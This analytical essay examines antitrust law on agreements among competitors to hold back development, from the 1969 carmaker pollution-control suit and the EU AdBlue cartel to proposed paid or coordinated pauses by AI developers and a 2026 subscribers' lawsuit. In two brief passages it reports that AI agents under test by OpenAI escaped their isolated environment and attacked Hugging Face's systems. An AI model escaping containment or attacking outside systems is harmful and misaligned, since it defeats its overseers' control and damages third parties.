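In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. It accused them of delaying the development of pollution controls as far back as 1953. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* described the main example, a device that feeds unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost the buyer $5 to $10. The companies fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models on, but the Justice Department claimed they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. It also accused executives of falsely calling new exhaust controls "technologically impossible" for all 1966 models. It said the carmakers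 gave way only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.

The carmakers had signed an agreement in 1955 to share their patents and technical data on pollution controls. Judge Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, noted that they had also agreed not to publish their research or offer a finished device to the public unless every company consented.

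A carmaker had little to lose by accepting such a veto. Cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people other than the driver, so a device might add to a car's price without attracting many buyers. The greater danger was that one company would fit a device and prove to regulators that the others could too, and the agreement removed that danger for all of them.

The companies denied wrongdoing. Chrysler said the charges would inhibit joint work on pollution that the government itself wanted, and the government had encouraged carmakers to work together. Nobody ever proved the charges in this suit. According to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970), a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment, and the parties settled after eight months of negotiation. States and cities asked for an admission of liability that would help their own damages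 claims. The carmakers refused to sign a settlement that included one, and the judge approved the settlement without it in October 1969.

The settlement was a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a finding of guilt. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let parts of it lapse, but Judge Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, set that agreement aside because the department had skipped the public procedure that federal law requires.

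The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) kept the decree's central rules for five more years. It barred the carmakers from agreeing to limit the development or sale of pollution controls or to delay installing them, but still allowed joint research that was otherwise lawful. It also required them to license their older patents on these devices free to anyone who asked, so outside companies could develop the devices even if the carmakers were slow.

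In 1973 the plaintiffs' lawyers told Judge Real that the carmakers were now "competing like crazy". This is good evidence because the statement weakened their own request for a further order. The decree may not be the only reason the carmakers were competing, since public pressure for cleaner cars was also growing.

Those plaintiffs, mostly states and cities, wanted the carmakers to fit pollution controls to older cars at the companies' expense. Real refused to order this. He was willing to assume that the companies had agreed to delay known devices, but he considered smog a public nuisance caused by the sale of millions of cars in open competition. He thought antitrust remedies could be used only to restore competition, not to clean the air. The decree could thus make the carmakers compete in future, but this suit brought no relief to people who had already breathed the smog.

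### The European car emissions decision

The European Commission had better evidence in a similar case half a century later. On July 8, 2021, it found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had held back the cleaning of diesel exhaust. All of them acknowledged their part and settled, according to EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021).

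Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. The carmakers used a system that sprays a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break these gases down. More AdBlue can clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department, explains that the companies coordinated tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged their assumptions about how much AdBlue a car would use. This conduct lasted from June 2009 to October 2014.

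Once the companies had agreed on those figures, none had to fear that another would sell a noticeably cleaner car. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reported that the EU's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said they had the technology to go beyond the legal limits and had colluded to avoid using it fully. Volkswagen had to pay close to €500 million and BMW close to €375 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had told the Commission about the cartel.

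The offense was agreeing with competitors not to clean beyond the legal minimum. Each company could lawfully have made that choice alone, for the same reasons of cost and convenience.

The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction by object, so it did not have to show that cars had become dirtier or more expensive. The companies' claim that they had never carried out the agreement was no defense, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted Legal Territory* points out. Article 101 lists limits on technical development among its examples of forbidden agreements, but this was the first cartel decision based only on such a limit. The Commission still had to prove that the companies had agreed. It dropped a similar charge about filters for gasoline cars because it had too little evidence, according to the law firm Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*.

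### Can safety excuse an agreement?

In both car cases, the companies agreed to do less for the public than they could have. Agreements that claim to protect the public are easier to sympathize with, but the Supreme Court has been only slightly more willing to allow them.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an association that had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead engineers to offer unrealistically low fees and then cut corners, which could make buildings and bridges dangerous.

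Justice John Paul Stevens held that this was no defense, even if competition sometimes led to bad work. Under the rule of reason, a judge asks whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but cannot ask whether competition is good, because Congress decided that when it passed the Sherman Act. Stevens added that an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the law, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all injure people if badly made.

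Even if companies persuade a judge to hold a full inquiry instead of applying the per se rule, they cannot argue that less competition would be safer. They may explain how their agreement improves competition.

The engineers' argument makes some economic sense. The people who drive over a bridge do not choose its designer, and a town that wants to save money may take too little account of their safety. Stevens's answer is most convincing on who should decide. Engineers earn more when clients cannot compare fees, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger. A legislature can set building codes or license engineers without relying on their judgment, but people are left unprotected if it does nothing. The association's rule was also very broad, covering simple projects and expert clients as well as cases where a low fee might be dangerous. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result,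 wanted to leave professions somewhat more room for ethical rules that limit competition.

*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) involved about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor people accused of crimes. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work. In September 1983 most of them refused to take new cases until the city paid more, a demand that many people supported. The courts were soon short of lawyers, and the city raised the rate to $35.

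The lawyers argued that higher pay would give defendants the better representation the Constitution entitles them to, and that the boycott was a political protest. Stevens accepted that their goal might be worthwhile and that they were free to lobby for it. But they were competitors who had agreed to withhold their services until a customer paid more. That was per se illegal, so the FTC did not have to prove they had market power. He compared the rule to a speed limit, which the police can enforce against a driver who has not hurt anyone.

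Three justices would have treated the boycott differently because it was also a form of expression. Justice William Brennan argued that the FTC should at least have to show that the lawyers had the power to force up prices, since a boycott without that power could succeed only by persuading people. The majority's rule is easier to apply, but it would condemn a boycott even if the public gained more than the customer lost.

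### Standards and joint projects

Companies can still defend safety work by showing that it helps competition or leaves it alone. When the European Commission's competition department closed its car inquiry, it listed eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to pursue. Six of them show how it drew the line:

| What the carmakers did together | Why officials left it alone |
|---|---|
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company set it up separately for its own models |
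| Concentrated joint research on liquid systems | Each could develop and sell other technologies |
| Chose one shape of filler neck | Drivers could use any AdBlue bottle or pump |
| Set minimum quality for certain parts | Each could demand higher quality |
| Planned places to refill AdBlue | They needed them to sell the cars, and could share only anonymous, combined data |
| Agreed on a position about future laws | They could use it only to influence legislation |

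The other two concerned the quality of AdBlue and warnings to refill the tank. The letter gives the department's opinion and does not bind the Commission. Its reasons are still consistent, because the tank-size agreement discouraged every company from doing better, which a minimum standard allows.

American courts also usually judge product standards under the rule of reason, because a common standard can help buyers compare products and trust what they buy. The companies that write a standard may still abuse it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit claimed that plastic conduit was a fire risk and packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to approve it. The Supreme Court upheld their liability to a plastic conduit maker, and noted that private standards deserve more trust when the process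 is fair and rests on expert judgment. A safety standard is therefore easier to defend if people without a stake in the result help write it, and if companies can meet it in their own way.

Some joint work also requires a limit on competition. White (1979), in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.*, considered whether two organizations could license the songs of thousands of composers for one negotiated fee. This was literally price-fixing, but the Court refused to condemn it as per se illegal. The license gave a broadcaster immediate access to all the music, which no composer could have offered alone.

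Sports leagues depend on cooperation in the same way. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), Stevens wrote that college teams cannot play football unless they agree on the rules, the size of the field and who may play. The Court therefore conducted a full inquiry into the association's television plan, even though the plan limited how many games each college could sell and effectively fixed the price.

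The plan failed the inquiry anyway. The association said that fewer televised games would protect ticket sales, but Stevens, citing the engineers' case, answered that the association could not restrict one product because people might prefer it to another. Colleges also did not need the limit to play football, so the value of the league could not justify it. The smog decree similarly allowed carmakers to develop a device together but required them to decide separately when to install it.

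## Judging a payment from one AI developer to another to pause

As of early December 2026, there was no known report of one AI developer paying another to pause. The companies that slowed down made the decision themselves. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) mentions no payment in its account of the delay.

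A paid pause is an agreement in which one AI developer gives another something of value to stop or slow specified development work for a time. It is one-sided if only the paid developer stops, and reciprocal if the payer stops too. Three published proposals have some of these features, though none involves one company paying cash to another.

### Proposals for holding back

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examined it under US antitrust law in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In Felstead's description, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. Other developers then receive a warning and stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger, add safeguards, and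 resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett offered four versions, and the legal risk depends on what binds the developers:

| Version | What binds the developers | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Only public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another | Considerable risk of per se condemnation as a limit on output |
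| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one outside auditor, who tells all of them to stop if one model fails | Still works like a limit on output, but objective tests by an independent auditor could support a full inquiry |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | No violation, because the companies are obeying the law |

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to separate agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

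Under this "assist clause", the company that stops also helps the leader, whereas in a paid pause the leader pays a rival to stop. Felstead thinks a bare promise to stop competing could count as OpenAI's own decision. But the other project would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and the two competitors would then have agreed that one of them will stop.

The clause carries similar risks under EU law. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, warned that two companies could violate Article 101 as soon as they agreed to such a clause, even if nothing triggered it. They advised OpenAI not to persuade competitors to adopt similar clauses. They also thought a company would run less risk if it moved its researchers to safety work instead of shutting down its AI development.

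The proposal closest to a paid pause is a pact between states. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states racing to develop a transformative form of AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology while checking that they do not build nuclear weapons.

In each round of the model, either state can pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has some chance of completing transformative AI. Completing it ends the race, rewards the winner and leaves the loser with a lasting loss. Under the pact, the trailing state does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

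The pact sometimes works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, both states keep the pact when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race. If the leader is three or more ahead, the laggard is too weak a threat for the leader to keep sharing.

Stafford and Trager also examined what happens if the leader pays money instead of sharing knowledge. The gap then grows with each discovery, until the leader has little to fear from the laggard and stops paying. The laggard expects this and goes back to racing before the gap gets that large. Because the leader expects that too, the two may never make a deal. Payments fail this way when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Under other conditions a cash deal holds, sometimes even when a deal to share knowledge would not.

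Companies can normally go to court to enforce their agreements, but a court will not enforce an illegal restraint of trade. If a paid pause violates antitrust law, the two companies are in much the same position as two states, which have no higher authority to enforce their bargains. Each company has to rely on the other's continuing interest in the deal.

### What would a $900 million payment buy?

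Suppose two AI developers compete closely and one is ahead. If the rival stops training and releasing new models for six months, the leader gains $300 million a month and the rival loses $100 million a month (both figures are invented). Even if neither company cares about safety, the leader will pay up to $1.8 billion for the pause, and the rival will accept anything over $600 million.

Suppose the leader also believes the rival's next model is dangerous, and would pay $500 million to avoid that danger for six months. The rival would still accept as little as $600 million, but the leader would now pay up to $2,300 million.

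| Six-month pause | Leader | Rival | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | +$1,800M | −$600M | +$1,200M |
| Leader pays $900M | +$900M | +$300M | +$1,200M |
| Leader pays $900M and values safety at $500M | +$1,400M | +$300M | +$1,700M |

A $900 million payment makes sense with or without the safety motive, so a judge cannot tell from its size why the leader paid. Only a payment above $1.8 billion would show that the leader wanted something besides profit.

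In this example, safety alone cannot explain the deal. The leader would pay only $500 million for safety, which is less than the rival's minimum, so if it pays $900 million, it must also expect at least $400 million in commercial gain. But a court would have trouble making this calculation in a real case. In a drug settlement, lawyers' bills help a court estimate how much of the payment can be explained by saved legal costs. There is no comparable record of what avoiding a danger was worth to the leader. If its managers testified that safety was worth $1 billion to them, a judge would have little to check that against.

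The leader's files and the terms of the contract would be better evidence. The files could show whether its managers discussed accidents or market share, and the contract would show whether the pause covered only the dangerous capability or every new product. A judge could also ask whether the leader would have paid the same amount to an equally dangerous developer that did not compete with it.

The joint gain of $1,200 million would come mostly from customers, who would pay more or use weaker models. They could lose a lot in six months. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that pace, a rival that paused for six months would miss an almost threefold increase in that length.

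With figures like these, the companies might not need a court to enforce the deal. The leader could pay $150 million each month, half of what it gains from the pause, and the rival would receive more than the $100 million it loses, so both would have a reason to continue. A lump sum at the start would be riskier for the leader, because the rival could take the money and resume training.

### Would the contract be per se illegal?

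A plaintiff would have little trouble proving an agreement. In return for its $900 million, the leader would want a contract specifying which work must stop, how to check that it had stopped, and when it could resume. Felstead points out that the terms that make a pause effective also help prove competitors agreed to it.

The case is harder without a contract. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four AI subscribers who sued in September 2026 over an alleged slowdown agreement built their complaint from the companies' public statements. That kind of evidence may carry more weight under EU law. Hua and Belfield cite an investigation of container shipping lines in which the European Commission took the preliminary view that public announcements of future price increases violated Article 101, although it had found no direct agreement.

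The two companies must also be actual or potential competitors. Hua and Belfield think a joint project is most likely to harm competition if each company could have built the technology alone, both are close to launching it, and no other viable competitor remains. If the rival argued that customers lost nothing from the pause because it lacked the staff or computing power to finish its next model, it would have to explain why the leader paid it $900 million to pause.

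No patent blocks the rival, so it is normally free to train and sell its next model. If a safety law banned that model, a promise not to release it would not deprive customers of a lawful product, much as the Wellbutrin buyers could not recover for the delay of a generic that might have infringed another company's patent. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported on December 2 that no new laws had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei first called publicly for more oversight.

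With no lawsuit to settle, the companies would have to explain the full $900 million some other way. Under the Georgia bar course ruling, a judge might find the payment illegal without asking for an explanation.

A promise to stop developing and selling a product is a limit on output, which courts usually treat as per se illegal. In a note on proposals to slow AI development, the law firm Holland & Knight warned that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers a naked limit on output. The firm contrasted a joint promise to slow development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would see these very differently, even if the companies had the same concerns in both cases.

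The companies could answer that courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with an arrangement. No judge has ruled on a pause triggered by a failed safety test. But courts are familiar with payments to a competitor to stop work, even if the technology is new. The companies' argument is more convincing for a pause tied to an independent test than for one that lasts six months whatever the tests show.

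The European Commission could probably treat the one-sided pause as a restriction by object, as it did the carmakers' agreement on AdBlue tanks. The companies would risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

### Safety as a justification

Even if the companies persuaded an American judge to hold a full inquiry, the engineers' case would bar them from arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey published by a business lobby, quotes an anonymous antitrust expert who cited that case in objecting to any weighing of safety benefits against harm to competition. The expert added that the agencies lack the expertise to do this and that companies would soon ask them to accept other social goals as excuses.

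The companies would therefore have to show that the pause improves competition. They could argue that customers cannot judge how safe a model is, and that a serious accident would make customers distrust every developer's products. Joint testing could help customers choose and persuade cautious ones to buy. These benefits might justify the testing, but they do not explain why the rival has to stop work for six months while the leader continues.

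EU law allows a restrictive agreement if the companies prove that it brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is necessary, and that competition remains in a substantial part of the market. Hua and Belfield doubted that AI developers could easily meet the first condition by arguing that a slower race is safer. Competition authorities usually expect rivalry to produce better products, so the developers would need evidence that this race makes AI more dangerous.

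The last condition leads to what Hua and Belfield call a "catch-22 scenario". A pause that most developers join slows the race but leaves too little competition, while one that few join is easier to defend but does less for safety. They suggest slowing the race while leaving enough strong competitors outside the agreement.

A plaintiff could also point to less restrictive ways to improve safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and neither had to stop developing its own to do so. The leader could pay for safety research, share its test results or have an outside auditor examine the rival's model. A narrower promise to pause might cover only the capability that failed a test and end when the rival fixed the problem.

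The rival could also pause on its own. Anthropic's delay shows that developers sometimes do this, and OpenAI paused some of its training after its AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. But a developer that accepts a short delay may not be willing to stop for six months. Anthropic's delay was also only partial, since its smaller research projects continued.

In an essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic explained why it might not go much further alone. It warned that a pause by one company would change who was ahead without giving society the wider deliberation it needs, and it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is a reasonable argument that a longer pause needs a reciprocal agreement. A leader that paid its rival to stop while continuing its own work would not solve the problem Anthropic described.

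### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A brand-name drug maker that pays the first generic challenger to delay can also hold back later generics, because of the first challenger's 180-day exclusivity. AI developers have no similar exclusivity, so if the leader pays one rival to pause, the others can continue.

Suppose most of the paused rival's customers would go to other developers, so the leader gains only $80 million a month. Over six months it gains $480 million, less than the rival's $600 million minimum, so profit alone no longer justifies a deal. If the leader also valued the safety benefit of the pause at $500 million, it could pay up to $980 million. A $900 million payment would then be fairly good evidence that it cared about something besides profit.

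However, the pause does less for safety if other developers are about to build equally dangerous models. Its safety value might then fall from $500 million to almost nothing, and the deal would not happen. A one-sided pause is worth most to the leader, for both profit and safety, when it has only one close rival, which is also when customers are likely to lose the most.

Developers in China are one source of continued competition. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' work closely. If American companies slowed down together, Chinese developers would have less new work to learn from and might slow down too. If only one American company paused, the effect would be weaker, because Chinese developers could still learn from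 the leader.

Paying one rival to pause may also encourage others to compete, as it can with drugs. AI developers would learn that they can earn hundreds of millions of dollars by getting close enough to worry the leader. They would have a reason to speed up, or at least to exaggerate their progress, and new developers might enter the field in the hope of being paid to stop.

Few people outside the two companies gain anything from a delayed generic drug. But a dangerous AI model could harm people who never used it, so a pause might be good for the public even if it is bad for customers. Suppose a pause costs customers $1.5 billion but lowers the chance of a $1 trillion accident by 0.2 percentage points. That reduces the expected accident losses by $2 billion, so the pause is worthwhile overall.

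The companies could not easily rely on that $2,000 million under US or EU law. A US court would ask about effects on competition. Under EU law, as Hua and Belfield describe it, the agreement has to leave consumers in the affected market no worse off overall, and here they lose $1,500 million. Some of these consumers would also benefit from avoiding the accident, but much of the saving would go to people outside the market.

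The two companies could not reliably estimate the risk either, because the leader profits from a higher estimate and the rival gets paid if the leader believes it. If the risk is one in a thousand, the saving falls to $1 billion and the pause costs more than it saves.

The uncertainty about what would have happened without the deal also differs. In a drug case, the main question is often whether the patent would have survived. In an AI case, the rival might have failed its own safety tests, run short of computing power or decided to delay the model anyway. If the rival had already planned a six-week delay, the contract buys only four and a half months of extra delay, which is worth about $1,350 million to the leader and costs the rival about $450 million. Both companies still gain from the $900 million payment, although half of it would cover the rival's loss from the extra delay.

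A plaintiff would not have to resolve this to prove a per se violation, but subscribers seeking damages would still have to show what they lost. If they would have paid the same monthly fee without the pause, they would need to prove that they would have had a better model, when it would have arrived and how much more it would have been worth to them.

### Changing the terms of the pause

In a reciprocal pause, the leader also stops and gives up profits from its own next model. Its safety motive is easier to believe if it loses more from its own pause than the $300 million a month it gains from the rival's absence. But both companies might profit by agreeing to spend less on new models, much as the carmakers avoided competing on cleaner exhaust. Customers would also lose improvements from both developers instead of one. A reciprocal pause may do more for safety, but legally it is still an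 agreement between competitors to limit output.

**Payment in computing power.** The leader could give the rival $900 million worth of computing time, which a court would value at the price the leader could have charged someone else. The rival's existing customers might lose less from the pause if the rival used the time to serve them. But if the rival saved it for a larger training run afterwards, the pause would only postpone the danger. The leader could require the rival to use it for safety tests, which would at least fit the stated reason for the payment.

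In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader shares knowledge with the laggard in return for its stopping, which avoids some duplicate research and lets the laggard learn from the leader's mistakes. Between companies, the shared knowledge might also improve the rival's current products. But the leader could license its discoveries without requiring the rival to stop its own research. Felstead warns that exchanging sensitive information, such as release dates, can weaken competition even without a formal agreement to hold back.

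The leader could also let the rival use its model through an online interface without revealing how it works, as Stafford and Trager suggest in a footnote. The rival could then sell services based on the leader's technology without developing its own further. GUK made a similar exchange when it sold GSK's paroxetine instead of its own. Customers would have two sellers, but both would depend on the same developer.

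**A fair price for safety work.** Suppose the leader pays the rival $900 million, and the rival agrees to do safety research that an independent laboratory would do for $200 million. The research explains only $200 million of the payment, and the remaining $700 million is enough to cover the rival's $600 million loss from pausing.

A payment of $200 million would be much easier to defend, especially if the rival could still decide whether to keep training new models. Its training might slow down anyway, because safety work can require the same engineers. UA.News reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. If a safety contract led to a similar shift, the delay would be a side effect of useful work, and the companies would not need a promise to pause.

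A government that paid the rival to pause would not be a competitor, and it could count benefits to people who never use AI. If it required the pause by law, the companies would not violate antitrust law by obeying. A charitable foundation could also pay without gaining market share, but if the leading developer gave it the money for this purpose, a court could treat that developer as the real payer.

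The foundation might instead pay several developers on condition that they all stop. This resembles the mutual-auditor version of coordinated pausing, in which separate contracts can add up to a joint limit on output. A government or foundation would need at least $600 million to persuade this one rival, and paying every close competitor could cost far more.

The leader could instead buy the rival outright. The Clayton Act would apply, but courts do not treat mergers between competitors as automatically illegal, so the law can be more open to a permanent purchase than to a six-month pause. This makes some sense because a merger can combine useful staff and equipment, and the authorities usually review large mergers in advance. They would probably still oppose a merger of the two leading developers.

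The leader could also buy only the dangerous project and leave the rival free to start another. If the leader then shelved the project, the deal would look like Questcor's purchase of Synacthen. The leader would have a better justification if independent testers had already found the model dangerous. But the rival would keep the engineers who built the model and could probably build a similar one, so the danger might return.

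### The best case for each side

The companies would have the best chance of a full inquiry if they began with a real joint safety project. Suppose an independent auditor finds that one developer's model can break into protected computer systems. The developer shares the evidence with its competitor, and they investigate together. Both stop work on that capability for up to 90 days but keep selling their current models and developing unrelated products. The auditor decides when the safeguards are good enough, and the leader pays only for extra tests, at market price.

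The developers could argue that the pause is ancillary to the investigation. A developer may not want to tell a competitor about a dangerous new capability if the competitor can use the information to get ahead. If both promise to stop, they can share what they know. They can also point to a documented danger, whereas the engineers' association had only a general warning that low fees might lead to unsafe work. In the July attack, according to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the isolated computer environment where OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face's systems.

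A plaintiff would answer that a confidentiality agreement could prevent the competitor from misusing the information without stopping its work. The companies would have to explain why that was not enough, perhaps by showing that engineers who had seen the evidence could not avoid using it in their own research. Even if the judge agreed to a full inquiry, the companies would still have to prove that the joint project helped competition.

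The case for condemning the $900 million deal is simpler. The leader pays one of its few close competitors to stop developing and selling new models while continuing its own work. No patent or safety law justifies the restriction, and customers have no say in it. The leader would gain from the contract even if the rival's model were perfectly safe. Another expert in the Chamber of Commerce survey said that industries have long used safety to justify standards that limit competition. If courts accepted every sincere fear as a defense, they would have to decide how dangerous an unreleased model is, and much of the evidence would come from companies that profit from the pause.

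Under current US law, the case against a one-sided cash payment is much stronger than the case against a short reciprocal pause tied to a joint investigation. A court would probably find the payment per se illegal even if the leader really was worried about safety. The companies could reasonably argue that the reciprocal pause deserves a full inquiry, though they could still lose. That argument is weaker if the leader pays more than the extra safety work costs, because the investigation does not explain the excess.

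## Getting legal permission for AI developers to slow down together

AI developers could lower the legal risk of a joint pause by getting the government's permission first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a form of permission in September 2026. The debate that followed was about voluntary coordination, not payments, but any legal route created for an unpaid pause might also matter to a paid one.

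### What Anthropic asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Holland & Knight describe his plan in three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives independent evaluators lasting access to its systems and staff, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
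2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, a model that can break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer took it further. Developers might also limit computing power, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to build better AI.
3. Governments extend the limits to undemocratic countries, with inspections to check compliance.

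The antitrust problem comes from developers agreeing on common limits. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei wrote that the government would not need to join the developers' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

A waiver for conversations would cover only part of this plan. It would let developers compare test results, but it would not cover a promise to train less, because that is a limit on output. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

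OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei about the pace but said OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the three needed no waiver to discuss it, The Indian Express reported. Both companies may be right, since existing law lets competitors discuss many safety problems, but they take a much larger legal risk if they agree on limits.

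### How officials and competitors replied

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University on September 15 that, in his personal view, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulation could keep out new competitors. He also said President Trump would set the government's AI policy. Trump had already rejected calls for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

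Other current and former officials thought the existing law was good enough, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet with any leading developer that had a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division earlier, said real collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products.

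These replies give little reassurance to developers that want to pause together. The 2014 policy statement Woodward pointed to lets companies share technical information about cyber threats but does not cover agreements about output or release dates. Kanter also said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make their products safe.

Some of the sharpest critics suspected Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the exemption request a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a small group of companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

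Critics raised two dangers. If only the leaders slow down, their customers lose, but a smaller developer such as Cohere gets a chance to catch up. If regulation also holds back the smaller developer, the leaders keep their position. Ferguson's worry about the combination is reasonable, because the exemption would let the leaders stop competing with one another while the regulation protected them from everyone else. But a pause that leaves out capable competitors does less for safety. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as writing that regulation covering all leading US developers would work best because it would reach those unwilling to cooperate.

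Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior official in the Antitrust Division, gave Clubic a simpler explanation for the request: the developers do not want to slow down alone while their rivals continue at full speed.

### Could preventing a catastrophe help competition?

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, thinks developers already have a good defense. He argued on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the law protects them as ancillary restraints.

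This argument avoids the problem that the engineers' association had, which lost because it argued that competition itself was dangerous. Lawrence can say that a disaster would destroy the market, so an agreement that prevents one leaves customers with more to buy. The argument works only if the danger to the market is large enough to justify what a pause costs customers. Suppose an accident would lead governments to suspend the most advanced models for a year, costing customers $50 billion. A pause that costs them $1.5 billion would have to reduce the chance of that accident by more than three percentage points to leave them better off. A court would also need better evidence of that reduction than the developers' own fears.

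Lawrence's point about ancillary restraints could help defend a pause tied to a joint investigation, but not a bare promise to slow down. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the developers have hurt their position by how they describe it, when they could have emphasized joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence. That framing would help only if the protocols were real, since courts look at what an agreement does.

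### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

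They allege that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves to coordinate a slowdown, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not allege that any company paid another to pause, and they do not object to a company slowing down on its own, joint lobbying for regulation, or a request for an exemption.

Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on September 12. Amodei published his essay, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded approvingly the same day. The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

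The July statement helps the subscribers' case because it suggests that slowing down alone was against each company's interest. If all the companies slow down, an agreement is then a more likely explanation. But the employees were calling for government support for a global effort, and companies are allowed to lobby the government together.

The September replies are also weak evidence of a deal. Altman promised to match Anthropic's use of independent evaluators, but evaluators can work inside a company without reducing its output. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

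Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest competitors made an agreement, not just that they behaved alike. The subscribers' best precedent may be *Interstate Circuit v. United States*, a 1939 case in which film distributors received an openly shared proposal and then acted on it. The Supreme Court held that competitors can form an illegal agreement by knowingly joining a common plan, even if they never negotiate with one another.

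The subscribers would still have to show that the developers acted on Amodei's proposal. OpenAI can attribute its training pauses to its own safety incidents, and Anthropic can say that it delayed its next model to strengthen safeguards.

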